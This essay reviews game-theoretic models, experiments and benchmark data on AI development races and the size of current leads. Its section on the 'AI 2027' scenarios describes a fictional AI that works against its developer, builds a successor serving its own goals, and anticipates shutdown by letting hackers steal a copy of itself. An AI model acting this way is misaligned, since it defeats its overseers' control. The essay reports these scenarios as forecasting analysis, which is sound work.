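In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that compete to deploy a risky technology, and they let the follower act. Each state's knowledge of the technology has three levels, and in each period the state has some chance of moving up one. At the third level, it has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

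A state with more knowledge can therefore deploy the same capability at less risk, which is close to what MIRI meant by the value of understanding. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, a follower that deploys its best version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time, while the leader can deploy a version that performs just as well with a 1% chance.

Whether a lead makes the race safer depends on enmity and on how well the follower's less advanced technology performs.

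- If either is very low, both states wait until one of them has mastered the technology, and there is no disaster.
- If they are moderate, the follower does not bother to deploy anything while it is behind. Once it catches up, both states deploy, so a race with a clear leader is safer than a tie.
- If both are high, the follower gambles on technology that it barely understands. It would be more careful if it drew level, because it could then get the same performance more safely. A tie is safer than a race with a leader.

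In the last case the leader may become less careful too, deploying early to win the race before the follower can cause a disaster. This is nearly the reverse of the 2013 result. A lead can therefore do harm unless it is so large that cutting corners would hardly help the follower. The follower then gives up, and the risk is often at its lowest.

These results hold only for certain ranges of the model's other parameters. Stafford and colleagues also assume that the states always settle on the safest available equilibrium, so real states could end up in a less safe one.

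In their model, partial understanding may also be worse than none if it gives developers just enough confidence to deploy. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version immediately if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the follower holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. Research that cut the danger from 21% to 16% would make each deployment safer but could make the race more dangerous, because both states would then deploy. Further improvements would then reduce the overall risk.

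A big lead could also make a deal harder to reach. *The IAEA Solution*, a related model of risky technologies, describes a deal in which the follower stays out of one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China is similar in form. But when the prize for being first is large, rivals in this model can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to make its offer once victory was clear, and by then the gap might be too large.

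### Luck, and races that states misjudged

The other missing ingredient is luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the 2013 set-up for two states but give the one with the lower score some chance of winning. How much chance depends on the race's decisiveness, m. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

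e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, rather than enmity. If it is ahead by 0.3, it wins 57% of the time when m is 1, 86% when m is 6 and almost always when m is 20.

When capabilities are public, a close race is still the most dangerous kind. As luck disappears, the leader's safety again approaches its lead divided by enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the follower's safety in that limit equals the leader's safety multiplied by one minus the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the follower 0.3. With an enmity of 1, the follower takes no precautions, and it will sometimes win if there is any luck in the race.

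More luck makes the race safer overall, because a state can no longer be confident that it will gain by cutting corners. Luck also affects whether public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, they are more dangerous only if m is above about 6. Below that, it is safer for the states to know each other's capabilities.

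Decisiveness may be high when a technology builds on an existing one and people know roughly what it takes to succeed. The race to build the atomic bomb came to fit this description. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States began to favour speed over safety. If AGI research becomes more predictable as developers get closer to building AGI, they may become less careful when care matters most.

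Emery-Xu and colleagues also offer four historical cases, of which the missile race of the 1950s is the most relevant to leads. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, apparently hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could, and in 1961 it discovered that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four and had been ahead for some time. A state responds to what it believes about who is ahead, and its rival has reasons to mislead it.

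South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme, and this set off no race among its rivals. The researchers chose these examples to fit their model, so they are weak evidence for it. The missile comparison is also imperfect, because building a thousand missiles is different from skipping a safety test.

### The number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between companies rather than states. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

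When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. The effect on safety depends on whether there are more or fewer firms than the critical number, and with fewer firms, more resources can improve safety.

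These results are mainly about the number of competitors, not who leads, but they suggest that developers will not always use spare resources for safety. A leader may use surplus computing power for precautions if it has one serious rival, but may put it all into speed if it has many.

Even the effect of the number of competitors is not settled. In an earlier model by one of the same economists (Polborn, 2025), danger requires at least two competitors, but each additional one makes the race less reckless. All the players in that model end up equally reckless, even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of recklessness can last. A leader that cared more about safety than its rivals would therefore be as reckless as they are.

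### People in an AI race

All these models assume that developers calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behave in a simulated race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both secretly chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps.

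A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players split the prize if they were tied. Unsafe moves also earned more in each round, 2.4 points instead of 1 against a safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

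Even in the 90% group, the temptation to play unsafe was strong. If two people play safe for nine rounds, each gets 59 points. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins outright and has a 90% chance of keeping about 110 points, for an expected payoff of 99. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and those who took more risks in a separate gambling task did not play unsafe more often. People did play unsafe somewhat more in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. One caption states the reverse, but the test statistics and regression estimates support this result. The finding in the paper's title came from looking through the data afterwards.

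That finding is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.11) if the analysis leaves out how the person played in the first round. When a player had just played unsafe, the effect of a lead disappeared and may have reversed. The estimates therefore suggest that a lead makes already careful people more careful but does little to restrain others.

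The game also gave followers a good reason, apart from fear, to be reckless. Only a winner, or a player who tied, could suffer the setback, so someone who was sure to lose could play unsafe in every remaining round and collect the higher payments at no risk. A player far in front had a large prize to protect. Because the rules gave leaders and followers such different incentives, it is surprising that the data show so small a difference. A real disaster would harm followers too, and in the models above that shared harm is what makes them more cautious.

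The opponent's last move predicted what people did much better than the size of the lead did. In the analysis that also accounts for position, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just played unsafe. A leader might therefore influence the race more through the example it sets than through the size of its lead. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, since each move depends on everything that came before it.

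### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game and compared 60 records of play per model with 340 of the human players. The models differed widely in how often they chose unsafe development in the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

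The models also reacted differently to risk. Gemini-3-Flash played unsafe in every round when the maximum risk was 10% and in 54% of rounds when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 12% to 15% of rounds at all three risk levels. Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never did at the highest.

To study the effect of position in the race, Pham and colleagues ran races with three to five companies, all played by copies of the same model. Some races used a neutral prompt, and others used a prompt that gave the company's head a particular attitude to risk. These are the shares of unsafe moves.

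| Model and prompt | Leading or tied for the lead | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no stated attitude | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no stated attitude | 84% | 85% | 87% |

Leaders are more careful in the top row, but much of the difference could arise without any company having reacted to its position. Companies that are level all count as leaders, so a race in which everyone plays safe consists entirely of careful leaders. Pham and colleagues suspect a similar problem in the risk-seeking row, where the leaders are the most reckless. Unsafe moves are faster, so the companies that make more of them tend to end up in front.

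The human data have the same complication, since winners had played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Data from the real industry would have it too, because a developer may have taken the lead by cutting corners. To isolate how a lead affects caution, an experimenter would have to assign leads at random.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. In the seven models' races, the prompt could matter far more than anything that happened in the game. Five of the seven were given prompts with a full range of attitudes, and switching from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised their unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. If a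 company let such a model make its decisions, those decisions would probably depend more on the company's instructions than on its lead.

In simulation games such as Intelligence Rising, people play companies and governments in an AI race. Unlike participants in these experiments, they can bargain, bluff, share research or sabotage each other. Such a game can reveal options that nobody had thought of, and it can show how a leader that meant to slow down might persuade itself not to. We can't infer from it how often real leaders would do so, because the organisers decide beforehand what a lead is worth and how likely a disaster is, and the players don't suffer the consequences if one happens.

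## How long can a leader slow down and stay ahead?

If two developers otherwise work at the same speed, the leader still finishes first as long as slowing down delays it by less than its lead. A developer that is six months ahead can stop for six months, or run at half speed for twelve, before the follower catches up. At three-quarters speed, its lead lasts two years. In general, a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − f) months if the leader runs at a fraction f of its normal speed.

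Because this budget is a fixed number of months, the leader can slow down more sharply near the end of the race. With a six-month lead and 24 months of work left, it must average at least 80% of its normal speed to finish first. With the same lead and six months of work left, half speed is enough. Delay near the end is probably also more useful, because the developer can use it to study the system that is actually dangerous. But if the leader waits until then to slow down, its lead may already have shrunk.

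Small delays add up too. If all work stopped during Anthropic's promised 14-day wait after each new model, the company would use up a six-month lead after 13 models. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would use up the same lead after two or three models, though the law would also delay domestic rivals.

The follower's reaction can change how long a leader can delay and still stay ahead. This table shows the maximum total delay for a leader with a six-month lead, with all work measured at the leader's normal speed.

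| What the follower does | Leader has 12 months of work left | Leader has 6 months of work left |
|---|---|---|
| Works at the leader's normal speed | 6 months | 6 months |
| Works 20% faster | 3 months | 4 months |
| Works 50% faster | None | 2 months |
| Works at half the speed | 24 months | 18 months |
| Slows down half as much as the leader does | 12 months | 12 months |
| Slows down exactly as much | No limit | No limit |

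A faster follower closes more of the gap when AGI is far off, because it has longer to catch up. A follower can also copy the leader's technology. If a leak saves it three months of work, the time the leader can spend on delays and still stay ahead immediately falls by three months.

It is hard to say which reaction is more likely, because the players Fernández Domingos and Han observed tended to copy their opponent but also favoured speed when behind. A leader therefore can't work out how long it can slow down and stay ahead without predicting how its rival will react, and the rival has to predict the leader too.

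### A safety threshold that moves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm can work at any speed from zero to a maximum, and can change speed at any moment. Safety, which covers both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, improves at a steady rate below that maximum.

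There is no danger while neither firm's capability exceeds the safety threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both firms face the same hazard rate, and a disaster ends both their profits for good. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because the firm's existing capability stays above the threshold until safety catches up.

This race has no finish line. A firm earns more when it advances and less when its rival does, so winning in this model means commercial success.

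Fudenberg and Koh focus on two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader goes at full speed until it is a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The best distance may be zero, in which case the leader slows down at once, or slowing down may not be worthwhile at any distance. When the firms are level and on the threshold, both advance at the same speed as safety.

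In this model, a leader that paces does not stay ahead, but once its rival catches up, the rival slows down too. If safety progresses at half the maximum speed, a leader on the threshold with a six-month lead will be level with its rival after twelve months, as in the simple arithmetic.

Which profile is an equilibrium depends on the hazard. In the table, g is a firm's speed when it chooses safety, as a fraction of its maximum speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The example uses α = 0.3 and β = 0.2 a year at full speed, and g = 0.5.

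| Hazard rate above the threshold | In the example | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 15% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 15% a year | Pacing, but not racing |

The example keeps the hazard constant above the threshold. If the hazard instead rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

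The 5% comes from the difference in how fast profits grow. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 a year, as long as there is no disaster. If both pace, it grows by 0.05 a year, and there is no danger. Joint racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth a year, which is not worth a hazard of more than 5% a year.

### Why a better joint outcome is not enough

Pacing earns both firms more, but that alone does not make it an equilibrium. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year, the firms discount future profits at 15% a year, and each must choose one speed and keep it forever. If they start level on the threshold, their payoffs, in years of current profit, are as follows.

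| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A 10, B 10 | A 3.3, B 20 |
| **A races** | A 20, B 3.3 | A 6.7, B 6.7 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. If B paces no matter what A does, A can raise its own growth from 5% to 20% a year by racing. For A, the extra 15 percentage points outweigh the 10% hazard.

Pacing is stable only because the firms can change their choice later. If A speeds up and B sees this and immediately follows, A gets 6.7 rather than 20, which is less than the 10 it had before. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this range, the threat to race forever once either firm speeds up is enough to keep both pacing.

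The same logic can also keep the firms racing. If A expects B to race regardless, A loses its position by slowing down, and B soon takes the frontier past the threshold anyway. When the hazard is between 5% and 15%, the outcome therefore depends on what the firms expect of each other. Above 15%, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will. Only the leader gains this way, because a follower's slowdown doesn't lower the frontier.

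A longer lead can make a firm less willing to slow down. With a hazard of 10% and the other numbers above, the formulas imply that a leader on the threshold will let its rival catch up only if its lead is less than about 2.7 years. With a hazard of 6%, the limit is about six months. A leader further ahead than that races forever. Pacing rewards the leader by getting its rival to slow down, but the rival does so only after it has caught up, and until then the leader's profit shrinks by 5% a year. This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

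If the firms are level but already above the threshold, they pause only if safety can catch up soon enough. In the same example, with a hazard of 10%, they would accept a pause of up to about 3.2 years. If safety needs longer, they keep racing, even though they are then in more danger of staying above the threshold for good.

The weakest assumption here is probably that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. A real leader would want to use its pause for safety research, for example by moving computing power to alignment, as Aschenbrenner proposed. In the model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety moved at 80% of the maximum speed, the two cutoffs would fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. But the model's firms cannot speed up safety themselves, and nobody knows the real hazard rate well enough to say which range it is in.

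### Progress that rivals cannot see

The threat to race works only if each firm can tell what the other is doing, but companies develop models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model so that a new capability stays hidden for a fixed time, and brings profit and risk only when the firm deploys it. A firm that breaks away can then run at full speed throughout the delay before its rival responds. If the rival is pacing at half speed and the delay is one year, the cheater gains a six-month lead, which it keeps even if the rival then races.

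The firms can't sustain pacing for any length of delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and they can always sustain it above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only up to a maximum delay, which in the example is about six months at a hazard of 5.5%, one year at 6%, and almost six years at 10%. Hidden models therefore matter a lot when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile, and much less when it is clearly higher.

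Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through evaluators from METR, which tests AI models. In their model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, so openness removes much of the reward for cheating. Openness can be dangerous in the 2013 model, where nobody can respond to what a rival does.

### When stopping is permanent

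At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* to ask why such coordination is difficult.

They published this model in July, two months before the other. In it, each firm advances at a fixed speed until it stops, and it can never restart. Only developing the technology further creates danger, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

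Even if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both can go much further than either would like. If the hazard rises steadily as the technology advances, and α = 0.3 and β = 0.2 again, both firms stop when the hazard reaches 30% a year, although both would have been better off stopping together at 10%. If one firm stopped at 10%, the other would prefer to go on alone, since its own progress would still raise its profit by 30% a year. At 30%, neither firm would gain by going on alone, so a firm that stops knows that its rival will follow.

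Now suppose each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground in the meantime and remains exposed to the danger its rival is still creating. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain. If the delay is short enough, the firms do stop, but each would rather stop second, and they go past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. This overshoot shrinks roughly in line with the delay.

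Distrust makes this much worse. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be a "crazy type" that never stops, and that the hazard is already high enough that two rational firms should stop immediately. For many detection speeds, trust falls into three zones.

- With low trust, no firm ever stops, because a firm that did would probably be stopping alone.
- With medium trust, rational firms may all stop immediately, but they may also race until there is a disaster. Neither is willing to go first.
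- With high trust, going first is worthwhile if the other firm seems likely to hold out. Two rational firms might still race forever, but the chance of this has an upper limit that falls as trust rises.

Better detection can move firms from the medium zone into the low one, but the effect of faster detection depends on how the firms stop. If they plan to stop at the same moment, each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. With faster detection, each firm loses less by waiting for that proof, so the plan is more likely to collapse. If one firm instead stops first and hopes that the other will follow, faster detection lets the other firm respond sooner, so the first firm loses less by going first.

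In one example, each firm believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The hazard rate is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year of racing. If the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 years, the firms are in the medium zone and might stop together. If it is between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race until there is a disaster. Only a delay below seven months makes it worthwhile to stop first.

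Even if detection takes only a month, the chance that two rational firms both race forever can be as high as 38%. With instant detection, the upper limit is still about 30%. Cooperation can work with so little trust only because the hazard is extreme and a successful stop is worth far more than racing. The specific delays shouldn't guide policy, but the example shows that a slow inspection system could be worse than none for firms that barely trust each other.

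The result also depends on firms stopping permanently. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can restart, the threat of restarting might support an earlier stop or prolong the race. A temporary wait like Anthropic's is therefore closer to the September model. If the danger persists after a firm stops, raising it uniformly can also prolong the race, because firms have less future profit to protect.

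### A lead spent and a lead kept in "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, follow a fictional leader through this decision twice. It is a scenario, published in April 2025, and they describe it as one of many possible futures. (2027 was the single year they then thought most likely for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.)

The leader is an American company called OpenBrain. In the autumn of 2027, its safety team finds circumstantial evidence that Agent-4, its best system, is working against the company. A Chinese project called DeepCent is two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to slow down.

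In the race ending of Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, OpenBrain stays ahead of every human rival, but its lead doesn't prevent catastrophe. DeepCent falls three months behind by November, and China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leadership asks the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" By then, Agent-4 has designed a successor that serves Agent-4's goals rather than the company's. The successor and its Chinese counterpart eventually make a deal, and the resulting system kills almost everyone in 2030.

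In the slowdown ending of Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, which could speed up AI research 70-fold, and builds a more transparent system that speeds it up only 20-fold. OpenBrain's lead is gone by December, about two months after the vote, which roughly matches the simple arithmetic. But besides pausing, the company gives up its best research tool, so it has to rebuild some of its capability while DeepCent advances.

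OpenBrain then gets ahead again with the government's help. The president uses emergency powers to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, against DeepCent's 10%. By January 2028 OpenBrain has a system that is both transparent and aligned, and by February it has a small lead again. The slowdown works because OpenBrain can regain the lead it gave up, and because a few months turn out to be enough to solve alignment. A company could not count on the same help if its government were unwilling to shut down its domestic rivals.

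We can't treat the two endings as evidence that slowing down works. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, because they found it most plausible. They then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point, so they had chosen the good result in advance. They think slowing down is the better choice at that point, but say they don't endorse many of the other decisions in either ending. Even in the good ending, the superintelligence obeys the committee, whose members happen to use their power fairly well.

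*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario from AI Futures, changes the size of the lead. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind, while DeepCent starts 2027 more than six months behind. At that point, OpenBrain could pause for a month alone and stay ahead, or for about six months if both American rivals paused too, as in Alexander's Plan C. None of the three pauses, because each expects to lose to the others if it does.

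When the president finally orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4 in October, the United States falls behind China within weeks. Agent-4 had expected a shutdown and let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, which DeepCent's model then learned from. The president then sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to its American rival Elaris Labs, which had earlier accepted slower progress to keep its model's reasoning readable.

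## How big are the leads today, and how long do they last?

By measurements made in 2026, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by two to eight months, and Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level at the top. These figures compare only released models, so they are an uncertain guide to who is ahead.

### Three months, seven months or eight

The most recent estimate measures how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail closed models, which people can use only through their developers. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale meant for comparisons over time, and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro,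 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. By the same measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The 93-day lag depends partly on when Raschka measured it. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and this kind of lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better. It also describes only the past, so we can't use it to predict when Moonshot will reach 368, the best closed model's current score.

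The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were 6-7 months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, and has a separate version for cybersecurity. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists the scores behind the estimate. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

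Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier of its general index since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models.

Other evaluations of DeepSeek V4 gave very different results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the Pro version performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, used a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and matched the Pro version to a closed model only 2.2 months older. Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 was behind therefore range from about two months to eight.

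Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. CAISI used nine benchmarks, including two whose questions were not public. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests across 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, on purpose or because its questions have leaked into their training data. If followers do more of this than leaders, public tests make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Another possible explanation is that the private tests happen to cover skills at which open models are worse.

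The size of the lead depends on the skill being measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index when it was announced in July 2026 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). The same month, however, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 software vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20.

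A developer can also pick a flattering benchmark. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, although Epoch's combined index places it six to seven months behind.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But the general estimates listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

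### The leading American companies

The ranking of the top closed developers depends on the test and sometimes changes from week to week. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave it 166 on Epoch's index, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 five points ahead. By late October, Epoch's score for GPT-6 Astra had risen to 169 and its score for Claude Fable 5.1 to 166, so a published score can change by more than the gap between first and second place.

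Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, three points behind the joint leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The best score on the index has risen by about 20 points over the past year, so three points is a little under two months of progress.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports an index score of 174, five points above the previous record. At the past year's pace of improvement, that is a three-month lead. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, and by November 26 Parekh reported that the two companies were tied on the index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) still ranked Fable 5.2 first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, though they thought the model was bad at software engineering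 (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

OpenAI must have had GPT-6.2 Astra nearly finished when Anthropic published, because it could hardly have done three months of work in a week. This means that the three-month lead was never real.

### Models the public has not seen

Outside estimates count from a model's release date, and Raschka warns that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models.

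Companies can wait months before releasing a model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI published o3 on December 20, 2024 and released it on April 16, 2025. That 117-day delay is longer than Kimi's entire lag behind the frontier. By contrast, Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon only two weeks before everyone else. Governments can also affect the release date. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should be released.

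In November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of how well its base models predict text, including, unusually, a model it had not released. Lower scores are better. Parekh reads the chart as showing GPT-6 Astra at about 0.78, GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.76 and the unreleased model near 0.73. The improvement from GPT-6.2 Astra, the best public model, to the unreleased one is therefore larger than the improvement between the two flagship releases, which came out about eleven weeks apart. These readings are approximate, and they can't be compared with Anthropic's or Google's results because each company measures prediction on its own data.

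If we know how long each side holds its models back, correcting a public lead is easy:

real lead = public lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the public lead is three months. If the leader holds models back for four months and the follower for one, the real lead is six months. If the delays are reversed, there is no lead. An outsider who sees only the releases can't tell these cases apart.

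The correction probably lengthens the United States' lead over China. Axios observed in August 2026 that some American developers were slowing releases because of security risks while Chinese developers went ahead with theirs. But the Chinese developer Z.ai was then giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. There is no good reason to expect the correction to favour either Anthropic or OpenAI over the other.

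The internal lead is what matters in a race to AGI, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build its next model.

### How followers catch up

A follower can learn from what others publish. Z.ai's GLM-5, released in February 2026, uses a method from DeepSeek, another follower, to save computation on long texts by processing only the most relevant parts (*GLM-5 Scales Up*). When several followers publish, each can build on the others' discoveries, while a secretive leader has to discover more by itself.

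Researchers also change jobs, and they take what they know with them. Former OpenAI employees, including Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, returned to Google in 2024 in a deal worth $2.7 billion and left for OpenAI 22 months later. A company can forbid its staff to take documents, but people who leave still remember which experiments failed and won't repeat them elsewhere. Staff moves probably narrow the leads between American companies more than the leads between rival countries, since it is harder to move between those countries.

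A follower can learn from the leader's finished product by training on its outputs, which is known as distillation. After the July cybersecurity tests, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the result. This explanation is unconfirmed but plausible, since the public versions of American models have safeguards against requests to write attacks, and someone collecting their answers would find few good examples to learn from. If it is correct, distillation lets a follower copy only what the leader makes available to the public.

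Stealing the leader's weights would be the fastest way to catch up, because the thief gets the finished model at once. Yudkowsky and Aschenbrenner worried about this, but there is no well-documented public case of a developer catching the leader this way. (A victim might not notice a theft, or might keep quiet about it.) In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, days after Meta had begun sharing them with approved researchers, but LLaMA was not the leading model. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model. Since November 4 any developer has been able to start from Kimi K3.1 Pro, though a developer can have a model's weights without knowing how to train a better one.

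Finally, a developer needs less computing power to reach a level that another has already reached. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 141.8 on Epoch's index, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.6), which had come out three months before. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek used 4.0 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train its model, about an eighth of the 3.3 × 10²⁵ that Anthropic used. These estimates leave out failed experiments, for which a leader presumably needs more computing power than a follower.

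Copying doesn't account for all of that saving. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), the simplest explanation for how such a small model could match the leading public American ones is that Z.ai is very good at its work. A research group at Tsinghua University released the first model in this line in 2021. A follower with strong engineers of its own could stay close even if the leader blocked every other way of catching up.

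### What keeps a leader ahead

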